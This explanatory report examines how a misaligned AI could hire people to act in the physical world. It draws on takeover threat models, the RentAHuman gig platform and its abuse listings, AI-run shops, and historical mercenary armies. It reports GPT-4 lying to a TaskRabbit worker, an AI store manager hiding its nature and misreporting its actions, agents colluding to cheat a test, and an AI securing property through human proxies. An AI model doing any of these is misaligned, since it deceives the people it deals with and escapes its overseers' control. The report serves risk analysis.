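# How far a misaligned AI with money could act in the physical world by hiring people

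## Why an AI without a body might hire people

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes such a system as one that "pursues unintended objectives". Most writing on the subject concerns software that runs in data centres, and software cannot carry a box, open a valve or stand at a gate. Anyone who argues that a misaligned AI could do great harm outside computers therefore has to explain how it would get physical work done. It could use robots, or it could pay people, which needs no new machinery.

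That answer appears as a step in several threat models. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, used to find where people could stop it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares the exercise to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers study plausible failures without having to prove that any of them will happen. He adds that someone building a threat model can either defend their assumptions about the future or take them as given and ask what follows. People writing about hiring mostly take as given that a misaligned AI exists, has at least partly escaped its makers' control, and has money, and they ask how much the money would buy.

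Researchers still dispute the opening assumption. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication (an AI copying itself so that it can run elsewhere). They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Their review is already dated because it only covers systems released up to mid-2025, and the eight properties don't include earning money or hiring people. However, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (software that plans and acts by itself over many steps) had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, largely to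 cheat on a test. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that for an AI with bad aims to cause harm, people would also have to deploy it somewhere it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do so. The report includes delegating tasks among the relevant capabilities. A bank account and a way to send messages would be modest access, but if the argument that follows is right, they might be enough.

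### Money in place of a body

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive, worked through the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He considers only whether AI systems could defeat humanity, not why they would want to. He assumes they can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

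Karnofsky first estimates how many copies of an AI system could run at once, drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. For a human-level system that arrives around 2036, he assumes about 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for running. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

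Those copies then earn money by trading on financial markets, doing research and developing valuable inventions. They use the money to rent more hardware and run more copies, and none of the steps so far requires a body.

An AI without a body still depends on servers in buildings, where people can switch them off. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They give human allies valuable intellectual property and instructions for making a lot of money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Since the headquarters officially belongs to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger. The AIs then earn more money, buy more land and computing power, build factories, and eventually build or seize enough weapons to win.

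The essay also considers a more cautious world, in which people confine human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. In this scenario, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies and starts earning money. To an outsider, this might look like people renting machines to run trading strategies.

Pay is only one of the ways these AIs win allies, and not the first that Karnofsky lists. The others include manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge. The allies also receive lucrative know-how. He adds in a footnote that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and send the money itself, by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, to anyone willing to deal with it.

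The mixture of allies matters because different kinds have different reasons to stay. Someone being blackmailed is still afraid after the payments end, and someone who expects a good position under the AIs wants them to succeed. A hired person, meaning someone who acts for pay and not from shared belief, kinship or legal duty, has neither reason. Karnofsky calculates the number of AIs with some care, but he doesn't estimate what the allies would cost or how many would do what they agreed to do. He calls this part of the essay "necessarily speculative". His conclusion doesn't depend on it, since his AIs might also hide on a company's own servers behind faked output, or already be operating military drones. But he assumes the hiring step without offering evidence for it.

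### The RAND report and the reply to it

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, found the same dependence on people when they worked out in detail how AI might wipe out humanity. Their report came out in May 2025, and its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

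Nuclear weapons would fall short of causing human extinction, even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so of them. A combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Climate change would cause extinction only with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these would be enough to make the planet uninhabitable, but someone would have to manufacture them without international monitors stepping in.

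The team drew four requirements from these cases. The AI would need to aim for human extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going once there were no humans left to maintain it. If any of these was missing, Vermeer wrote, the project would fail. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), The Sociable's summary of the report, says that in the pathogen scenario the AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act physically. In both accounts the AI gets its helpers by persuasion or deceit, and neither mentions wages.

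Critics of the report argued in a published reply that an AI could get money by breaking into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, then hire people to do whatever it needed. They also rejected extinction as the test, because conquerors seldom kill all their subjects and an AI that had gained control could take its time deciding what to do next. They made the point about hiring in one sentence of a passage they called speculative, and did not discuss whether people would accept such work or finish it.

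RAND's condition for the pathogen scenario already allowed human help as an alternative to robots, so the disagreement over hiring is about how hard that help would be to get. Vermeer treats getting it as a serious constraint, while his critics assume the AI could buy it. Their reply does not address the fact that an AI that pays people to keep its power stations running still depends on people, so hiring cannot satisfy RAND's requirement that the AI survive without human maintainers. Hiring does matter for harm short of extinction, for a seizure of control, and for any period before machines can take over the work.

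How long that period might last depends on robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots could one day be a single software update away from serving a hostile AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without any human labour within 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years. Neither thinks today's humanoid robots can replace human workers.

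Not all industrial work needs a body. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* uses American job data to estimate which tasks would be needed in an economy devoted to making more robots and computer chips, and what it would take to automate them. More than half of the tasks are either unnecessary in such an economy or could be done by a remote worker. Another 14% consist of operating machines or of reading and judging things, which an AI could do with the right sensors. The remaining third require movement and manual dexterity. About half of that manual work takes place in factories, where conditions are controlled and automation has gone furthest. The rest is either outdoor work, such as construction, or maintenance and repair, which is especially hard to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. The estimate assumes an AI that can do essentially all remote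 work. If it is roughly right, such an AI would mainly need to hire people for manual jobs, such as electricians, rather than clerks or planners.

### Five levels of reach

"Hiring people" can mean anything from paying for an errand to raising an army, and evidence about one may be of little use in understanding the other. Hiring falls into five levels of reach, which differ in what the payer needs from the people involved. The payer is the person, state or AI that supplies the money and wants the work done.

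1. Errands. Someone does a small, usually harmless task, like one that The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* found on the RentAHuman marketplace: $100 to stand in a crowded spot with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign".
2. A single harmful act. Someone sets fire to a warehouse for a fee.
3. Running or guarding a site. A small staff keeps the power on and the doors locked in a rented building full of servers.
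4. Fielding an armed force. Several hundred fighters hold a port or a mine against the local army.
5. Supplying an industrial workforce. Crews keep mines, power stations and chip factories going so that the AI can keep running and grow, a job for which Cotra and Lee have suggested anything from about a thousand people to tens of millions.

The jobs differ in how long people must stay and the risks involved, as well as in head count. An errand is over in an hour, and the person who runs it may not know or care who is paying. Arson is quick too, but it can lead to prison, so the fee has to outweigh that risk or the arsonist has to underestimate it. A guard has to come back the next day, while fighters have to stay under fire, and they could turn their weapons on the person who pays them. An industrial workforce has to keep showing up for years, in full view of neighbours, tax offices and the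 police. Lee doubted that people would put up with the arrangement he and Cotra discussed, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do.

The arguments above tend to shift from one level to another, but an AI's ability to hire someone for an errand doesn't show that it could operate at the higher levels. The allies in Karnofsky's scenario who rent servers and buy property are running a site. Defending that site against a government would take an armed force, unless drones did the fighting or the government hesitated to attack. Making several hundred megatons of greenhouse gas would take an industrial workforce or enough machines to replace one.

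### Why hired forces are the closest evidence

For tasks much beyond errands, most of the evidence has to come from cases where humans did the paying, and few of them were in the position of a misaligned AI. A national army can rely on legal duty and put deserters on trial. Guerrilla movements rely on belief, and crime families rely on kinship. An ordinary employer has mainly money to offer, but employer and employee can sue each other, and the work seldom puts the employee's life at risk. A misaligned AI would have very little besides money. It would share no country or kin with the people it paid, and no court would enforce a contract to commit a crime on its behalf.

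The nearest human counterpart to such an AI is a ruler, faction or company that pays strangers to fight. In this report, a hired force is an armed group that fights or guards for pay. Its payer has money but no claim on its loyalty, and the work is dangerous enough to test how much money can achieve without loyalty. The comparison is imperfect because rulers who hired fighters usually had territory and troops of their own to fall back on, whereas an AI would have neither but might deal with thousands of people at once. Smaller jobs have closer parallels. The best comparison for a single harmful act is a saboteur whom an intelligence service pays through an intermediary, meaning a captain, company, recruiter or platform that stands between the payer and the hired people. The best comparison for errands is the online labour market.

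Hired forces include mercenaries and private military companies. In everyday speech, a mercenary is someone who fights for money in another country's war. International law defines the term much more narrowly. Under Article 47 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person must meet all six conditions to count as a mercenary. The person must have been recruited specially to fight in an armed conflict and must take a direct part in the hostilities. The main motive must be private gain, and a party to the conflict, or someone acting for it, must have promised the person substantially more than that party pays its own soldiers of similar rank. The person must not be a national of a party to the conflict, live in territory that a party controls, belong to a party's armed forces, or be there on official duty as a member of another state's forces.

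Fighters paid by an AI could easily fall outside that definition, because the promise of money has to come from a party to the conflict or someone acting on its behalf. A 1989 United Nations convention also counts as mercenaries certain foreigners recruited outside any war for a concerted act of violence meant to overthrow a government. In their case, it does not require the money to come from a warring party.

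A private military company is a business that sells military or security services. The Montreux Document, a statement of good practice that 17 states agreed in 2008, treats private military and security companies as one category, whatever a firm calls itself. Its examples of their services include armed guarding of people, convoys and buildings, operating weapons systems, detaining prisoners, and advising or training local forces. Many of their employees do not legally count as mercenaries, either because they guard and do not fight or because they are citizens of a country at war. A payer who hires one of these companies does not need to find, equip or discipline fighters, because the company does that.

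## What AI systems can hire people to do today

RentAHuman, the site with the $100 sign-holding job, opened in February 2026. Its founder, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo, designed it for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. Its listings are the obvious source of evidence about errands, and researchers have examined them twice. Evidence about longer jobs comes mainly from a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where AI systems recruited the staff.

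### A hire from posting to payment

A payer on RentAHuman starts by posting a listing, called a bounty, that states the task, the price and the proof of completion required. People post through the website, while AI agents can post through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A single bounty can offer places to hundreds of workers, so a payer who wants 500 people to follow a social media account only has to post once.

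An AI agent can wait for people to apply, or it can search the profiles by skill and location and message people directly, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, but a profile only shows that someone signed up. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, written by an Iranian lawyer, reports that the lawyer learned while registering that bounties were unavailable in Iran.

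The payer picks an applicant, or lets an AI agent pick one. The hired person does the job and sends back proof. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that 58% of listings asked for written confirmation, 37% for photos and 31% for something that identified the worker.

A third party is supposed to hold the money in escrow and release it once the payer has approved the work. Payers can use the payment company Stripe, a cryptocurrency wallet or credit on the platform. An AI agent has no legal identity, as JURIST points out, so the contract has to belong to someone else, such as the agent's developer or the company that owns the account.

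Escrow protects only people whom the payer has formally accepted. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), one of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. The payer got what the listing asked for without owing him anything. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

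*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for holding a sign in a Budapest square for two hours. Someone else took a €9 job in Porto, which was to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason for the task.

### What the first listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. Each listing carried an identifier that depended on how the poster had logged in, which showed that 204 were posted through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Software channels therefore accounted for 99 listings, about a third of the total. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

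The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and more than 97% of them were unfilled, though the paper's figures for the exact rate disagree. A table broken down by channel gives a fill rate of 0.8%, or roughly 100 places. In the text, 295 of the listings are described as at least partly filled, which cannot be right because another table shows 168 still open and 50 cancelled. The same passage then treats 295 as the number of places filled, which would be a rate of 2.4%. Payers had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone being hired.

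The number of applications is also uncertain, since the paper gives both 50,953 and 29,953. The lower figure matches the breakdown by channel and is probably right. Even using that figure, there were at least 100 applications for every place filled. Applying takes little effort, and some applicants might have backed out, but the site clearly had plenty of people willing to apply. It seems to have lacked payers who followed through.

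Few of these early jobs required someone to be in a particular place. The paper counts 14 on-site listings but also gives their share as 8.3% of the total, which would be 25 listings. In a second sample, which YeckehZaare took at the end of May, 48.5% of listings called for some action in the physical world. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a job open to people anywhere can still involve going outside to photograph something.

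### Abuse, and how easily the site could have caught it

Mehta and Deshkumar independently marked which of the 303 listings looked relevant to security, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They sorted the suspicious listings into six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | An example | Median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk | $13 |
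| Posing as someone else | 4 | Sitting job interviews under another person's profile | $60 an hour |
| Scouting and checking | 12 | Photographing a glacier with GPS data attached | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account, with 500 places on offer | $1 |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passwords | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link | $4 |

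The paper's summary gives $25 as the price of buying such services, but that is the median for all the listings, and most of the abusive ones were cheaper. The categories are also broad. Under scouting, Mehta and Deshkumar included a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30, and requests to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Both could be entirely innocent. They could also be part of something worse, and the person making the phone call would have no way of knowing. (Whether such a person would be criminally liable is a separate matter.)

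Even the plainly dishonest listings, posted openly on a public website, attracted applicants. One bulk email job received 87 applications, the request for help with one-time passwords received 79, and an offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform received 35. The counts don't show how many applicants understood what they were applying for, or how many would have gone through with it.

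The researchers then wrote seven simple rules to see whether the site could have screened out the abuse. Six of the rules look for suspicious content, such as requests to create accounts, share passwords or move the conversation to another messaging service. The seventh picks out listings that offer many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was a false positive.

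The rules are probably less accurate than that result suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the same 303 listings they tested them on. They didn't count obvious spam as false positives, and they confirmed two borderline listings as abusive only after the rules had flagged them. The totals also don't match: the table of abuse adds up to 35 listings, but the test of the rules includes 51 abusive ones. Depending on which is right, 12% or 17% of the site's listings were abusive.

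They describe the rules as a bare minimum and expect a sophisticated poster to get past them. But the rules would have caught the crudest listings. In February nobody appeared to be checking, and requests for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the poster wanted. A platform that can read every listing before anyone takes the job could stop some of them if its owners chose to look.

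### Who is doing the hiring

Most listings appear to come from humans rather than AI agents, even though a third of the February listings came through software. For his study, YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and removed those that didn't offer a task, such as advertisements for the poster's own services. Of the 779 that remained, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an AI agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Two rival sites he searched were almost empty.

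Liteplo agrees that people do most of the posting, and told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". That description covers both people who write a listing by hand and people who tell an AI agent to get a job done and leave the rest to it.

The labels can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the user or the platform chooses them and they can't be checked against the public data. They were plainly unreliable in February, when all 99 listings that came through software were labelled "human" and at least one of the accounts behind them had used the display name "Claude".

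The channel is a better guide to how a listing reached the site, but it doesn't show who decided to post it. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is too fast for someone writing each one by hand. Mehta and Deshkumar also found listings that told workers to send their results to an address on the poster's own computer, where a program would presumably collect them. Both findings are good evidence of automation, but a person with a short script and a list of tasks could have produced either without AI. Conversely, an AI agent operating an ordinary web browser would look like a person using the website.

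Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent for a photograph of a rival's window display. The agent decides to hire someone, writes the listing, chooses an applicant and approves the payment. The owner's neighbour writes a listing himself and has his AI agent post it. The two listings could look identical to an outsider, although the first AI made several decisions and the second made none. In both cases a person set the aim, whereas a misaligned AI would be hiring people for an aim of its own. Establishing that would require seeing its instructions and a record of what it did.

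The sign in Budapest read "An AI hired me for this job", but the person who offered the money was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site.

It is less clear who was behind some of the February listings. An account named "Cursor Agent", after a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. Another, named "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think that AI agents may have posted listings like these without their users' approval, but acknowledge that they can't rule out a person behind them. People who wanted attention in the site's first two weeks had an obvious reason to pose as AIs.

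YeckehZaare found that three quarters of the 72 listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot called for physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human. However, the agent and bot listings came from only 20 display names, and 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork. He made several comparisons after seeing the data and treats the pattern as something for a later study to test.

### AI systems that recruited staff

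In the best-known case of an AI hiring someone, the AI had much more human help than people often assume. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser by itself, so a researcher operated the site for it and guided it along the way. The test showed that a model could lie convincingly to someone it was trying to hire, but not that it could carry out a hire from beginning to end.

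Three years later, AI systems could do most of a recruiter's job. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has put AI systems in charge of real businesses. Because it did the setup itself, it knows what the systems decided and where people stepped in.

In San Francisco, the company signed a three-year lease on a shop and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of turning it into a profitable business. Luna could go online and had a company payment card and a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone. The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

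Luna posted job listings and interviewed candidates by phone. It didn't tell some of them that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. Felix Johnson, one of the people it hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. He came out of the interview "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised", Moneywise reported.

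However, Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so a worker who doubts the AI can still rely on an ordinary firm or sue it. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time staff, while a part-time employee told Pirate Wires that Luna had hired three people.

Luna was a much weaker manager than recruiter. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and lied about what it had done in the store, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), though an AI wrote that summary. The part-time employee described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had.

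Another worker came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

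Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm and started with a budget of $21,000. When the café needed a barista, Fortune reported, Mona advertised the job, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made the offer without help. It also arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It sends the staff instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

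Within about a month, Mona had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists some of the purchases: 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days Mona ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the model can no longer take it into account.

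Forgetting explains much of what went wrong in both places, and better models or record-keeping could fix it. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. People taking advantage of an AI manager may be harder to deal with. Wall Street Journal reporters bankrupted an earlier Andon Labs project, a vending machine, by talking the AI into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Someone paid by an AI to do a job it can't see would have a stronger motive than reporters looking for a story.

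Neither business had made a profit by the latest reports, which for the San Francisco store date from August. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was selling fewer than ten items or orders on most days, and that the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. This is weak evidence against threat models in which an AI pays its helpers out of its own earnings, because small shops and cafés are difficult businesses for anyone, and Karnofsky's AIs make their money from trading and inventions instead.

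### Which levels of reach this covers

The evidence is strongest for errands. An AI agent has the tools to advertise a task, choose someone, check a photograph and release the payment, and plenty of people will apply. It is unknown how often AI agents have done all of this without a person directing them. Neither study of RentAHuman had access to private messages or a way to follow jobs through to payment.

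The February listings show that people will publicly apply for individual jobs that look like fraud. None of the six kinds of abuse in the listings involved violence or property damage, and someone who would open a fake email account for $15 might well refuse to set fire to a warehouse for any amount. There is also no record of whether anyone completed the fraudulent jobs.

The shop and the café come close to the third level, running or guarding a site. In both, an AI recruited a small staff and directed them for months, which no AI could do at the time of the TaskRabbit test. But the businesses were legal and open about what they were, and the staff faced no danger. A company held the lease in San Francisco, guaranteed the wages and intervened when the AI lost track of its own rules. A misaligned AI running a hidden server building would need to find someone to do those things, or manage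 without them. No AI system has yet hired anything resembling an armed force or an industrial workforce.

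## Why a hired person would trust an unseen payer

Luna's staff in San Francisco could count on Andon Labs for their wages. If an AI hired people on its own account, they would have only its promise to pay, and no court would enforce that promise if the job was illegal.

A promise to pay after the job is hard to believe even when the payer means it. Before the job, the payer wants the work done and has every reason to offer good money, but once it is done, the payer can save the whole fee by disappearing. A person who anticipates this may turn down a job that would have left both of them better off. This is a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when whoever makes it would later gain by breaking it.

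Paying in advance shifts the risk to the payer, because the hired person can take the money and do nothing. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) describes the fears on both sides in the market for contract killing. Customers can't be sure that a killer is competent or will go through with it, while killers worry that the customer won't pay the agreed sum or will name them if questioned by the police.

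### How doubt raises the price

Suppose someone gets an offer of a risky job, with payment on completion. They should accept it if

p·w − q·L ≥ r

Here w is the pay, and p is the hired person's estimate of the chance that the payer will hand it over. q is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss from getting caught, and r is what the person could earn doing something else. Roddy and Holt trace this view of crime to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the rewards against the risk of punishment.

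Rearranging the condition gives (r + q·L) / p as the lowest pay the person would accept. If r = $2,000, q = 0.1 and L = $50,000, the risk of getting caught costs the person $5,000 on average. A payer the person trusts completely (p = 1) would then have to offer at least $7,000, and a less trusted payer would have to offer more.

| Believed chance of payment (p) | Lowest acceptable pay |
| --- | --- |
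| 1.0 | $7,000 |
| 0.9 | $7,800 |
| 0.6 | $11,700 |
| 0.3 | $23,300 |

Honest payers bear this extra cost, since a cheat never intended to pay. They can't always solve the problem by offering more. An offer of $23,300 for a $7,000 job looks like a trick or a police trap, and the payer would also gain more by cheating. If the worker's estimated chance of being paid, p, falls as fast as the offered pay, w, rises, no offer is high enough to persuade the worker.

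An advance works better because the hired person discounts only the remaining payment for the risk of not being paid. If the payer hands over half at the start, the price at p = 0.3 drops from $23,300 to about $10,800, but the payer could lose $5,400 to someone who walks away. If the job is worth $15,000 to the payer, the advance is a good bet only if the hired person is at least 56% likely to do the work.

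The sums assume someone who weighs gains and losses coolly, but real people misjudge their chances of getting caught, and some would not risk prison for any amount. Poverty lowers r. *From Landsknecht to Soldier*, a study of infantry in the sixteenth-century Low Countries, describes how population growth and falling living standards pushed people into soldiering, where they put up with stricter discipline because "they simply had nowhere else to go". But even someone with no other income would still want $16,700 at p = 0.3 in the example, because the risk of getting caught hasn't changed.

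### When armies went unpaid

Unlike people hired by an unseen payer, soldiers hired by a ruler knew who was paying them and roughly how rich that ruler was. A ruler who broke promises to them could face an armed crowd.

Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, lost a 24-year war with Rome in 241 BC and had to bring home about 20,000 soldiers from Sicily. The historian Hoyos notes that they included conscripts from Carthage's Libyan subjects and mercenaries from around the western Mediterranean, and that back pay was a particular grievance. The Greek historian Polybius, who left the fullest account of the revolt that followed, blamed Carthage for it.

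Gesco, the commander who organised the evacuation, shipped the soldiers to Carthage in small groups so that the city could pay off each group and send it away before the next arrived. But the city was short of money, and its leaders hoped the men would accept less once they were all together. They let the groups gather in the city, then moved everyone to the town of Sicca with one gold coin each for expenses. With nothing to do there, the soldiers added up what Carthage owed them, including bonuses that generals had promised at dangerous moments. When another general, Hanno, asked them to give up part of their pay, more than 20,000 marched on Carthage and camped nearby at Tunis.

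Carthage then agreed to everything. The soldiers next asked for the value of the horses they had lost, and then for their overdue grain rations, valued at the highest price grain had reached during the war. Gesco arrived with cash and began paying them, one nationality at a time.

Two men who feared punishment stopped it. Spendius was a runaway slave who faced execution if his Roman master got him back, and Mathos was a Libyan who had led the protests. They warned the Libyan soldiers that Carthage would take revenge on them once the foreigners had been paid and gone home. The soldiers seized Gesco and the money, and later killed him.

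By this point Carthage was handing over the money, but it could not make a believable promise about how it would treat the men after their army had broken up. Anyone who does dangerous work for a powerful payer has the same worry, and a higher fee does little to settle it. The Libyan towns, which had been heavily taxed during the war, joined the revolt and gave the rebels enough money to cover the back pay themselves. Carthage took three years and four months to win, and it lost Sardinia after its garrison there also mutinied.

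Spain's Army of Flanders, which fought the Dutch Revolt, had the same trouble for decades. Parker (2006), in *El ejército de Flandes y el Camino Español*, counts more than 45 mutinies between 1572 and 1607, at least 21 of them after 1596. Many lasted a year or longer. Soldiers had enlisted until the army disbanded, which could take 30 years, and deserters lost their claim to back pay, so mutiny was the only way to collect it before the war ended.

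The mutineers threw out their officers, elected a leader and a council, took over a walled town and lived off the surrounding villages. They then demanded all their back pay from the government, including what the army owed to dead comrades. They also demanded a full pardon, with guarantees, and passports for those who wished to leave, so the Spanish government had to provide the assurance that Carthage could not. Parker treats these mutinies as an early form of collective bargaining. *All of Us, In One Voice, Demand What's Owed Us* (Sherer, 2014) likewise compares earlier mutinies by Spanish infantry in Italy to strikes.

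*Military Rebellion and Reason of State* (Kattenberg, 2016) follows one mutiny that began in the village of Hamont around Christmas 1599. The government couldn't pay the roughly 3,000 mutineers at once, so it settled them in the town of Diest with a daily allowance until it could. The following summer, a general had to beg them for "the tremendous favour" of fighting for the government at the battle of Nieuwpoort, and about 2,000 agreed. The mutineers stayed in Diest until February 1601, and the final settlement came to 518,000 escudos. The settlement and the allowance together cost about 16% of what Madrid sent the army in a year. Within months of the move to Diest, a new group of mutineers demanded the same terms and got a town of its own.

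Even a payer who wants to settle may not know how much to pay. After a mutiny at Antwerp in 1574, the army's accountants had to work from seven-year-old company lists. Newcomers were posing as veterans, and nobody could work out how much each man had already been paid. According to Parker, the government eventually accepted all 4,562 mutineers, paid half of what they claimed and ignored any earlier part payments.

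Spain usually paid its soldiers in the end, which helps explain why so many put up with waiting. The king would still be there next year, and a man who lived to collect his arrears could go home rich. Soldiers would have had much less reason to wait for a stranger who was years behind on their pay.

Emperor Charles V lost control of a campaign in Italy because he lacked the cash to pay his soldiers. By the spring of 1527 they had gone more than a year without pay, according to EHNE's *A Prelude to the Wars of Religion*. Georg von Frundsberg had raised the army's German troops partly by borrowing money and selling his silver and his wife's jewellery, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, but he couldn't restore order when they rebelled in March. That month the emperor's viceroy agreed a truce with Pope Clement VII, but according to the encyclopedia article *Rome, Sack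 of*, the army's commander, the Duke of Bourbon, and his men refused to honour it. In a letter of 26 April, included in British History Online's *Spain*, a collection of state papers, an imperial secretary reported that paying the troops would take 200,000 ducats.

Bourbon promised his soldiers the plunder of Rome instead. He died in the first assault, and they looted the city for eight days. At least 12,000 people died. Plunder suits a payer with no credit, because soldiers collect it themselves and don't have to trust anyone. But it gave the emperor little control. His soldiers robbed and killed his own allies in the city, and they didn't leave Rome until February 1528.

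The soldiers were still owed wages after the plunder. In July the Germans mutinied again, and the Spaniards followed a day later. According to a report in British History Online, the Spaniards agreed to stay in return for a promise of 50,000 ducats, which the pope was to provide that month. The Germans were to get 100,000 at once and security for the rest.

### What made pay believable

Long before 1527, Italian cities had developed better ways to hire soldiers. A city would sign a written contract, called a condotta, with a captain who brought his own company. The contract set the number of soldiers and horses, the length of service and the pay, and often gave the city an option to extend. The captain normally received an advance to help equip his troops before the campaign, which the city deducted from later wages. City officials inspected the company at regular musters and cut the pay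 if men or horses were missing.

The soldiers had to trust the captain, who was the intermediary, and this could help the payer. A captain who had put his own money into a company, as Frundsberg did, gave recruits some reason to believe that he expected the payer to pay. The captain also had a reputation to protect, since he would want to recruit again.

A city's promise was also more believable. Florence and Venice could raise money for a war by borrowing from their own citizens and repaying them out of taxes. Many of the lenders had influence in the government, which gave the city a reason to honour its debts, and its record of repayment made it easier to borrow again. The Spanish crown repeatedly defaulted, so it could not rely on its credit in the same way.

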